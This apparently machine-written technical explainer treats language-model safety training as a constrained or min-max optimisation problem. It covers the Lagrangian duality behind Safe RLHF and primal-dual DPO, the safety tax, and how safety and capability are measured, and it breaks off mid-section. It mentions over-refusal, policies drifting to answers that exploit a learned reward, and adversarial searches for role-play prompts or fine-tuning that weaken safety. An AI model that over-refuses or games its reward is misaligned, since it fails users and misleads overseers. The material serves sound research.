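# Safety alignment of language models as a min-max problem: capability gains under safety constraints

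## Capability, safety and what it means to optimise both

Safety alignment trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and keep harmful material out of its answers. Capability training makes the same model better at mathematics, programming, science questions and ordinary requests. Both adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, so a step that improves safety can damage capability, and vice versa. Researchers can state both aims as a single optimisation problem, which is to make the answers as good as possible while keeping the average harm below a limit. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for problems with limits, turn this into a min-max problem, a search for the point that is lowest in one direction and highest in another.

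### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by earning rewards for its actions, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy. It is usually written π, and π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. Language is a simple case of the general theory because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole answer usually counts as one action and gets one score, and the answer does not determine the next prompt.

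A model that has only learned to predict web text is a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then drifts into executive orders, calendar facts and other web page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of office and stops. The training methods that produce this improvement also make a model safe.

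### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers, raising the probability of each word in them. For safety, the examples typically pair a harmful request with a refusal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, so learning from their preferences requires no ideal answer to copy. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score the chosen answer higher. In the usual version, a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made InstructGPT from GPT-3 this way, using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for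 reinforcement learning.

The reward is a score for how helpful or correct an answer is, and a learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want. If training pushes the score far enough, the policy drifts to answers that score well and are not good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model, the model as it was before the training step. They measure that distance by the KL divergence:

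$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a reply. If the reference model refuses half the time and the trained model refuses 90 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. If the reference model refuses only once in a thousand times, the same trained model has a divergence of 5.9. A KL penalty therefore weighs heavily against teaching a model to do something it almost never did before, whether that is refusing a prompt or writing a proof.

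The cost is a score for how harmful an answer is, kept separate from the reward. Detailed instructions for making a poison can have a high reward and a high cost, while a curt refusal is low on both. An annotator who has to combine both judgements in one ranking must decide alone how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities. Lambert describes such methods as far simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but he judges that reinforcement learning still does better.

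*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the group by subtracting the group's mean reward and, in the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to learning.

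Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the correct one or by running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. RLVR combined with GRPO is now a common way to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models, so most of the difference comes from training.

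Wang and colleagues reserve the term "verifiable reward" for rewards computed by a simple deterministic function rather than judged by a large model. Nobody has such a function for harm in general. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also call the four safety rewards in *SAVeR²* verifiable, but a language model scores all four. Experiments that train on mathematics and safety together usually check the mathematics exactly and use another model to estimate safety.

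### Three ways to pursue two aims

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them with fixed weights. Sun and colleagues do this within their safety objective, summing scores for harmless content, usefulness, consistency between reasoning and answer, and recognition of harmful intent, with weights set by hand. Choosing the weights is difficult because they determine how much harm is accepted for a given gain in usefulness, and the developer has to set them before knowing how much harm will remain. The same weights can leave a different amount of harm with another model or another set of prompts.

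A developer can also train for one aim after the other, for example reasoning first and safety second. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this order. It is convenient because separate teams can work with separate data. But the safety stage's objective contains no term for reasoning, so how much of its earlier skill the model keeps depends on how far the weights move.

The remaining option is to maximise the reward subject to a limit on the cost, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) do in *Safe RLHF*. The developer sets the safety limit, d, and the algorithm finds the weight, which is the multiplier λ. When the average cost of the model's current answers is above the limit, the algorithm raises the multiplier, and the next policy updates put more emphasis on avoiding harm. When the average is below the limit, it lowers the multiplier, but never below zero, and the updates shift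 back towards improving the reward. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes the multiplier as an adaptively optimised coefficient. Because the limit applies to an average, a model can meet it while still giving a few very harmful answers, if most of its answers are mild. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, so it is only as reliable as that model.

Real pipelines mix these options. Lambert reports that the recipe for DeepSeek-R1 starts with reasoning training and ends with a stage that trains on reasoning problems and human preferences together. In the newer recipes he describes, developers train separate specialist models and then distil them into one.

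### Two meanings of min-max

In the constrained problem, the "max" is over the multiplier. Dai and colleagues define a penalised loss, which is the multiplier times the excess cost, minus the reward. They choose the policy's weights to minimise the largest value this loss can take as the multiplier varies. If a policy breaks the limit, its loss grows without bound as the multiplier grows, so that policy can never be the minimum. The multiplier is a single number, and maximising over it serves only to enforce the limit. Authors who maximise the reward instead of minimising its negative write the same problem as a max-min.

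In worst-case training, the "max" runs over attacks. For each state of the model, an inner search looks for the prompt that draws out the most harmful answer, such as a request wrapped in role play. Alternatively, it looks for the small change to the weights that most weakens the model's safety, which someone with a copy of the model could make by fine-tuning it. The outer minimisation trains the model to stay safe under these attacks. No search can cover all prompts or weight changes, so the training protects only against attacks that the search can find.

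The two formulations have nearly identical notation but provide quite different guarantees. A policy may satisfy a safety limit on average and still fail badly on one clever prompt. If a policy withstands every attack in training, it may have become safe by refusing far too much, because the worst-case objective doesn't prevent this unless the developer adds a term for helpfulness. Some methods combine the two, with an inner search for attacks and a multiplier on the result.

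### How researchers measure both sides

The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection and used a moderation model to judge the answers. Other researchers report the share of safe answers instead, or call the harmful-response rate the attack success rate when the prompts are attempts to trick the model. For reasoning models, the rate also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or only the final answer. Sun and colleagues point out that the reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

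A model's measured safety can depend heavily on the choice of prompts and judge, so a single score can mislead. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on the safety dataset R1-ACT. On three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard as the main judge, an average of 98.4 per cent of its answers were safe. On BeaverTails, with a different judge, 40.0 per cent were harmful.

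Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It needs its own test, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero.

Researchers mostly measure capability as accuracy on fixed sets of questions with known answers. For coding tests such as HumanEval, they run short programs that the model writes. The table gives the sizes of common test sets. The counts come from Xie and colleagues, except for AIME24, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

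| Test set | What it contains | Items | One item, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | competition mathematics | 30 | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 198 | 0.5 |
| MATH500 | advanced mathematics | 500 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 1,319 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | questions from 14 disciplines | 12,032 | 0.01 |
| JBB-Behaviors | harmful requests | 100 | 1.0 |
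| WildJailbreak | disguised harmful requests | 250 | 0.4 |
| StrongREJECT | harmful requests | 313 | 0.3 |
| BeaverTails | harmful requests | 1,000 | 0.1 |

AIME24 has 30 problems, so a fall of ten points means three fewer solved. The score of a model that solves 40 per cent of such problems would vary by about nine points (one standard error) between sets of 30 by chance alone, so a drop of that size is weak evidence unless other tests agree. Formatting also affects scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the layout of the questions in Lambada, a language test, changed accuracy far more than the safety measure under study did.

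Safety training can make a model less accurate, because training on refusals changes weights that the model also uses for tasks such as writing proofs. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, because these share vocabulary with harmful ones, and a model that sees certain words only next to refusals gets little training signal to tell the two apart. Both problems can occur in the same model. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in average score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training, counted as zero if the score rises. By that definition, a model that keeps all its mathematical ability but starts to refuse one in five questions about household chemicals has a safety tax of zero. Showing that a safety method preserves capability without causing over-refusal therefore requires reporting both accuracy and over-refusal.

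### From "alignment tax" to "safety tax"

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones, a possible loss they called an alignment tax. They used a mild intervention, placing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each question, and compared results with and without the conversations on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did worse with the conversations and the two largest did better. On Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues reported that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation.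 Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text removed much of the loss, and human raters liked the answers no less.

Alignment in those papers meant helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so the tax did not come from safety training alone. In 2023 Dai and colleagues separated harmlessness from helpfulness by giving harm its own score and limit. In 2025 Huang and colleagues coined "safety tax" for a narrower loss, the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model loses in safety training.

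Proofs, training experiments and observations of released models provide different kinds of evidence about that loss. A proof can establish that a conflict must exist, or that the multiplier method comes within a known distance of the best possible policy, but only for models that meet its assumptions, and real networks may not. In a training experiment, researchers start from one model and vary one ingredient, so they can identify what caused a change. However, the finding is established only for the model, data and tests used, and the models are often much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers can also measure gradients, the directions in which each aim would change the weights, to see whether the aims conflict at a given step, but these measurements do not show the combined effect of a whole training run. Observational studies cover the models people actually use. *What Matters For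 Safety Alignment?* (2026), for example, compares 32 models and attributes the safety of the best three to their built-in reasoning, but released models also differ in size, data and the effort their makers put into safety, and a ranking cannot separate those causes.

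## Theory: how a safety limit becomes a min-max problem

Write r(x,y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and c(x,y) for its cost. A developer who wants the most helpful policy within a safety limit d has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\le d$$

The averages are over the training prompts and the policy π's answers to them. The coefficient β > 0 weights the KL penalty, so a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model. The value of the policy, F(π), is the mean reward minus the penalty.

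### From a limit to a multiplier

The Lagrangian subtracts from the value a charge for every unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=F(\pi)-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-d\right),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

Suppose the policy comes first, and then the multiplier λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the charge grows without bound and L has no lowest point. If the mean cost is below the limit, any positive λ would add to L, so the smallest L comes from λ = 0 and equals the value itself. Maximising this smallest L over policies therefore solves the original problem:

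$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}L(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{\pi:\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\le d}F(\pi)$$

With the signs reversed, this is the min-max form.

Nobody can train in this order, because the multiplier responds to a finished policy. If λ comes first, training is ordinary again: for a fixed λ, maximising L is the same as RLHF with the combined score r − λc in place of r. The maximum, seen as a function of λ, is the dual function:

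$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)$$

For any policy that meets the limit, L is at least as large as F whatever λ is. So D(λ) is never below the best value of the constrained problem, and the minimum of D is the tightest upper bound on that value. Any difference between the two is the duality gap.

### When the order does not matter

If π may be any assignment of probabilities to answers, the gap is zero as long as some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit. This mild requirement is called Slater's condition, and the absence of a gap is called strong duality. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this as its starting point. (This is not the Huang team that coined "safety tax".)

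Let v(d) be the best value that any policy reaches under the limit d. Averaging the answer probabilities of the best policies for two different limits gives a new policy. Its mean cost is no higher than the average of the two limits. Its value is at least the average of the two values, because the mean reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. So v is concave, and a straight line that touches its graph at one point can stay on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the multiplier.

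The strictly safe policy keeps the slope finite. At the tightest limit that any policy can meet, the graph may rise vertically, and then no finite multiplier is large enough. With a strictly safe policy π̄ available, the best multiplier is at most

$$\frac{F(\pi^{*})-F(\bar\pi)}{d-\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[c]}$$

where π* is the best policy within the limit. That is the value lost by moving from π* to π̄, divided by the slack that π̄ leaves. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider the condition reasonable in practice, since a model that refuses harmful questions would meet it, though it would be less helpful.

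### The best policy for each multiplier

For a fixed λ, the best policy has an explicit formula:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_{\lambda}(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the formula, take its logarithm, solve for r − λc and put the result into the training objective. For each prompt this gives

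$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z_{\lambda}(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\lambda})$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_λ is the only maximiser. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the combined score. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability under π_λ.

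The same identity gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda)=\lambda d+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The slope of D at λ is d minus the mean cost of π_λ. Its curvature is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Variance cannot be negative, so D is convex, and a search that keeps moving downhill reaches its minimum. *Safe RLHF* approximates this search by moving the multiplier λ against the slope. At the minimum, either the mean cost equals d, or λ is zero and the limit has no effect.

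### An example with three answers

Suppose one prompt has three possible answers. A detailed harmful answer has reward 2 and cost 1, a vague answer has reward 1 and cost 0, and a refusal with safety advice has reward 0 and cost −1. The reference model gives each with probability one third, β is 1 and the safety limit d is 0. The combined scores are 2 − λ, 1 and λ, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores.

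| λ | Harmful | Vague | Refusal | Mean reward | Mean cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.575 | 1.309 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.425 | −0.575 | 1.309 |

At λ = 0 the policy exceeds the safety limit by 0.575. At λ = 2 it is safer than the limit requires, and its reward is lower as a result. The dual function is lowest at λ = 1, where the mean cost is 0. The policy there equals the reference model, so its KL penalty is zero and its value is 1. This equals D(1), so there is no duality gap.

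The multiplier is the rate at which the best value rises as the developer relaxes the limit d. Relaxing d from 0 to 0.1 raises the best value from 1 to 1.0925. The increase is slightly less than 0.1 times the initial multiplier of 1, because the multiplier falls to 0.85 along the way. The multiplier also satisfies the upper bound from the previous heading, which is 1.46 with the λ = 2 policy as the strictly safe one.

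At λ = 1 a third of the answers are still harmful, because refusals have negative cost and offset the harmful answers in the average. The mathematics correctly enforces the developer's constraint, but that constraint limits only the average. Du and colleagues write down a stricter version, in which every answer must stay within the limit, but set it aside as hard to solve with neural networks. Some limits used in practice are stricter than an average, including caps on the share of harmful answers.

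### Finding the multiplier before training

The formula for D uses only averages over the reference model's answers, so D can be computed without training a policy. Huang and colleagues therefore find λ first and then train the language model once, which they call one-shot alignment. Earlier methods that followed the slope of D had to train a new policy at every step to measure its mean cost.

Their procedure first samples answers from the reference model and scores each with a reward model and a cost model. The developer then minimises D on these stored scores. With one limit, this is a search over a single number, and the same scores can be reused for any limit or β. Finally, the developer uses the combined score r − λc to label pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer more likely to be marked as preferred, and trains the model on those labels with DPO. Developers without reward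 and cost models can use DPO-trained models instead.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. They set the limit relative to the reference model, requiring the mean safety score to improve by at least a margin b. Using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they computed the multiplier and the improvement the theory predicts for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, then trained a model with each multiplier. The measured improvements followed the predicted curve closely and nearly met the margins. Larger multipliers made the models safer but less helpful. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods compared, which included DPO on a single aim and a model trained by Safe RLHF. The variant without reward and cost models did slightly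 worse.

The agreement between prediction and measurement is good evidence that a real network can come near π_λ, at least at this size and with one limit. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the cost model that set the limit also scored the result, so the comparison would not reveal an error in that model. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the two score models cause proportionally small losses in value and small violations of the limit. They assume that the truly best policy also meets the limit according to the flawed cost model, which Du and colleagues object is hard to verify.

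The computed multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a small sample misses the rare, very safe answers that a strict margin depends on.

### The same curve from the other side

A developer may care more about protecting capability and ask for the safest model that loses little of it. Let F₀ be the value of the base model, meaning the capable model before safety training, and let ε be the loss that the developer will accept. The reversed problem is

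$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi)\ge F_{0}-\varepsilon$$

Its multiplier μ penalises lost value. For positive μ, minimising E[c] − μF(π) gives the same policy as maximising F(π) − E[c]/μ, so the solution is again π_λ, with λ = 1/μ.

If the base model in the three-answer example is the λ = 0 policy, its value is 1.309. If the developer accepts a loss of 0.309, the lowest mean cost is 0, reached by giving all three answers with equal probability. This is the same policy that the limit d = 0 produced. Varying d gives the best value for each cost, and varying ε gives the lowest cost for each value, so both problems trace the graph of v.

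The choice between the two forms depends on which limit the developer can justify in advance. An absolute cost limit requires a cost model whose scores have a meaningful scale, whereas a tolerated loss of two points on a mathematics test is easy to state and check. Null-space projection, which confines safety updates to directions that barely affect general ability, uses the reversed form.

### When the policy is a network

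So far, π could be any assignment of probabilities to answers. A language model can produce only the policies that some setting of its weights gives. These do not form a convex set, because a single network usually cannot reproduce the average of the answer probabilities of two networks of the same design. The graph of v can then have a dent, and a straight line lying above the graph cannot touch the bottom of the dent.

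A model with one adjustable weight can show a gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual. Let the weight θ lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and suppose the model answers a share θ of harmful requests and a share θ² of harmless ones. The safety limit allows it to answer at most half of the harmful requests. The reward is the share of harmless requests answered, with no KL penalty for now. The best setting within the limit is θ = 0.5, with a reward of 0.25. The Lagrangian is θ² − λ(θ − 0.5), which curves upwards in θ, so for every multiplier λ its maximum lies at one of the two ends and never at θ = 0.5. Below λ = 1, the maximum is at θ = 0.99, where the model answers almost everything. Above λ = 1, it is at θ = 0.01, where the model refuses almost everything. The dual function is lowest at λ = 1, where its value is 0.49, so the gap is 0.24.

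A KL penalty adds curvature of the opposite sign to the Lagrangian, which reduces the gap but may not remove it. For example, the gap is still 0.18 when harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the reference model answers half of each, and β is 0.1.

The gap is at most the value that the developer loses by using this network instead of an unrestricted policy. This is because network policies are a subset of all policies, so the network's dual function never lies above the unrestricted one, whose lowest point equals the best value any policy can achieve within the limit. The gap is small for a network that can come close to the ideal policy while meeting the limit, but large for the one-weight model, which cannot separate harmful from harmless requests. According to Du and colleagues, *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses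 on this gap between the two problems for parameterised policies.

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in general. They use a number, ε_bias, to measure how poorly the network can represent the improvements that training calls for, which is zero if the network can produce every policy. Their bound on the average loss of reward falls as training continues, but never below the square root of ε_bias. Their bound on the average violation of the limit has a floor proportional to that square root. They expect ε_bias to be negligible for large networks. They also assume that changing the weights in any direction noticeably alters the policy, which is not true of a network with redundant weights.

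Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, claim the stronger result that training ends near the best policy the network can represent, together with its multiplier. Their conditions include a strictly safe network policy and a convex set of weights, but not a convex set of policies. The one-weight model shows that these conditions are not enough. Its weights form an interval, θ = 0.1 is strictly safe, and every answer keeps a positive probability. Yet θ = 0.5 is not the best response to any multiplier, so training has no pair of policy and multiplier to settle on. In a supporting lemma, Li and colleagues mistakenly treat the set of network policies as convex, although they assumed this only of the weights. That step is valid for a policy stored as a table, with a separate number for every prompt and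 answer, but for a language model the existence of a strictly safe policy does not establish the result.

### Why alternating updates can circle

Even without a duality gap, training can fail to reach the solution. Most methods repeatedly make small updates to the policy and the multiplier. The simplest example of failure is L = xy, where x tries to raise L and y tries to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the simultaneous updates are x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx. Each pair of updates rotates the point (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the point is 64 per cent farther away after 100 steps.

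In safety training, the multiplier rises as long as the model is too harmful. When the mean cost returns to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak and keeps pushing the model towards refusal. It comes down only after the cost has been below the limit for a while, and then harmful answers return. With small enough steps, the average over all rounds approaches the solution, and most classical guarantees concern that average. But Li and colleagues point out that developers deploy the model from the last round.

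They demonstrate the circling on a problem with one prompt and two answers, where the limit allows the higher-reward answer at most 30 per cent of the time, β is 0.05 and both step sizes are 0.6. Plain updates keep oscillating. The KL penalty damps the swings, so whether they persist depends largely on the step size. If both updates happen at once and the policy step follows the natural gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the policy, errors grow by about 2 per cent per step in a linear approximation around the solution. They would shrink if the multiplier step size were below about 0.24.

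Optimistic updates counter the circling by anticipating the next step. In the version that Li and colleagues run on a language model, the multiplier responds to 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of the latest excess cost g_t, which extends the most recent trend by one step. If the excess was 0.5 in the last round and is 0.2 now, a plain update still raises the multiplier. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it lowers the multiplier while the cost is still above the limit.

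For unrestricted policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution, with a bound on the distance that shrinks by a constant factor per round. They assume that a strictly safe policy exists, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. That minimum cannot exceed one divided by the number of possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten fragments. The error term in their result for networks contains the training error divided by this minimum, so the bound is useless in practice for a language model, even leaving aside the problem with convexity.

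Their experiment again used Alpaca-7b-reproduced and the *Safe RLHF* score models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better than the plain method on both reward and safety. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to put the plain method in its unstable range. The result shows that optimism helps there, but not whether it beats the plain method with well-tuned step sizes.

### What primal-dual DPO guarantees

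Safe RLHF keeps a reward model, a cost model and the policy in memory, while the method of Du and colleagues needs only two trained models. Their difficulty is that DPO needs preference pairs ranked by the combined score r − λc, but people compare answers for helpfulness and for harm separately.

They get around this by reading the formula for π_λ backwards. Solved for the cost, it becomes

$$c(x,y)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\lambda}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log Z_{\lambda}(x)\right)$$

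The Z term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, leaving the difference in their rewards and the probabilities that the policy being trained assigns to them. They take the reward difference from a model already trained by ordinary DPO on helpfulness, so they can fit the policy directly to people's judgements of which answer is more harmful. After each round, they estimate the new policy's mean cost from yes-or-no safety judgements and adjust λ.

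With high probability, the loss of value and the violation of the limit both provably shrink towards zero as the number of rounds K, the number of safety judgements and the amount of preference data grow. The part of the error that comes from alternating falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, each of which trains a model. The preference data must also cover the answers that the policies give. A second algorithm removes this condition by collecting new comparisons during training and favouring answers that the existing data cover poorly.

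The guarantee requires a strictly safe policy, a known upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the safety limit, and human choices that follow the standard preference model. It also requires the search to run over all policies of the exponential form above, which a network may not be able to represent. Du and colleagues leave networks to future work because the problem may then not be convex. The error bound also grows with the number of possible prompt-answer pairs, so it describes how the error shrinks but doesn't give a usable figure for a language model.

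The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the K policies that training produced. In the one-weight model, a developer who chooses between the two extreme settings with equal probability gets a mean cost of 0.5 and a mean reward of 0.49, the value that no single setting could reach. Random choice closes the gap, but half of the draws give a policy that answers 99 per cent of harmful requests.

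The versions that Du and colleagues tested differ from the one they analysed. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ using a cost model instead of human judges. This took less than an hour of further training. Measured by the *Safe RLHF* score models, both versions did better than all the alternatives on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Beaver-v3, a Safe RLHF model, did better than both on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. However, training Beaver-v3 required keeping all three models in memory, and there is no proof for its final policy.

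## Theory: when safety and capability must conflict

Duality shows how to find the best policy within a safety limit, but not how much reward is lost by imposing that limit. The loss depends on whether and how the two goals conflict. Sometimes the goals themselves are incompatible. If one rater prefers working instructions for a poison and another prefers a refusal to the same prompt, no model can satisfy both. In other cases, the goals are compatible, but limits on the model and its training create a conflict. Proving theorems and refusing poison requests involve different prompts, so a perfect model could do both. A real model has limited capacity, data and training steps, so training it for one may still harm the other.

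*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of the trade-off between safety and capability when a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on a new task. It analyses two ways to protect the model's safety. Case I limits the loss on a set of safety examples, and Case II keeps the weights close to those of the aligned model.

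### Case I: a limit on the safety loss

The developer often has no access to the original safety data and uses a stand-in set. Each set consists of prompts with example answers, and the loss on a set is the average of −log P(y|x), which is low when the model gives the example answers a high probability. Chen and colleagues replace the limit on the stand-in loss with a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

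Here λ has the multiplier's role, but the developer sets it by hand. Safety means copying example answers, with no separate cost score.

The safety gap, G_s, is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss there. It equals the average KL divergence between the target answers and the model's answers. The capability gap, G_f, is the same quantity for the task data. The first theorem bounds the safety gap by four terms:

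$$G_s=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)+O\!\left(\|\hat D-D_s\|_{TV}\right)+O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\|\mu_s(x)-\hat\mu(x)\|_{TV}\right)+O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(x)\,\|\,\hat\mu(x))\right)$$

D_s and D̂ are the distributions of prompts in the original and stand-in data, and μ_s(x) and μ̂(x) are the corresponding target answers to prompt x. The first term shrinks as λ grows. The second is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which measures how much their probabilities differ. The last two measure how much the target answers differ. If the stand-in data is the same as the original data, only the first term remains.

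The O notation omits a constant C, which limits how improbable an answer may be. The proof requires a lower bound on log-probabilities, but the assumption as printed gives only an upper bound, which any model satisfies. An answer of 200 word fragments, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of −139. With C = 139 and λ = 0.9, the first term is about 300 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so the theorem is useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not its size.

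The second theorem bounds the capability gap:

$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x\ \text{in both sets}}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x))$$

The sum runs over prompts that occur in both the stand-in data and the task data. Each prompt adds its share of the stand-in data times the divergence between the safety answer μ̂(x) and the task answer μ_f(x). Suppose λ is 0.5, a tenth of the stand-in data is on shared prompts, and the divergence there is 2 nats. The capability gap is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 nats, so the model gives the task's answers at most about 10 per cent less probability, on a geometric average, than an ideal model would. If there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero.

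The proof compares the trained model with a spliced one, which gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safety answer to all others. The spliced model has no capability gap, and its only excess safety loss is on shared prompts. Since the trained model has the lowest combined loss, any excess task loss must be offset by a lower safety penalty than the spliced model's, and the sum above is the most by which that penalty can be lower.

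This argument requires that a single setting of the weights produce the spliced model. Chen and colleagues assume only that the model can represent each set of target answers. Under the stronger assumption, the model always has enough capacity, so the only remaining conflicts in Case I are between the aims.

The exact capability gap is also easy to calculate for such an unrestricted model. On a shared prompt, the best model mixes the two target answer distributions, weighting the task target by the prompt's share of the task data and the safety target by λ times its share of the safety data. Suppose the shared prompts are also a tenth of the task data. On these prompts, refusals make up all of the safety answers and 13.5 per cent of the task answers, which gives the divergence of 2 nats. The trained model refuses 42 per cent of the time on them, and the capability gap is 0.02 nats, a fifth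 of the bound. The bound is even looser when the conflict is sharper: if only one in a million task answers is a refusal, the bound is 0.69 nats and the actual gap is 0.04.

### Case II: staying close to the aligned weights

Case II needs no safety data. The developer trains for the task but keeps the weights θ within a distance ε of the aligned weights θ_s. (The KL penalty in reinforcement learning also limits drift in safety, but it measures distance between answer probabilities.) The third and fourth theorems are

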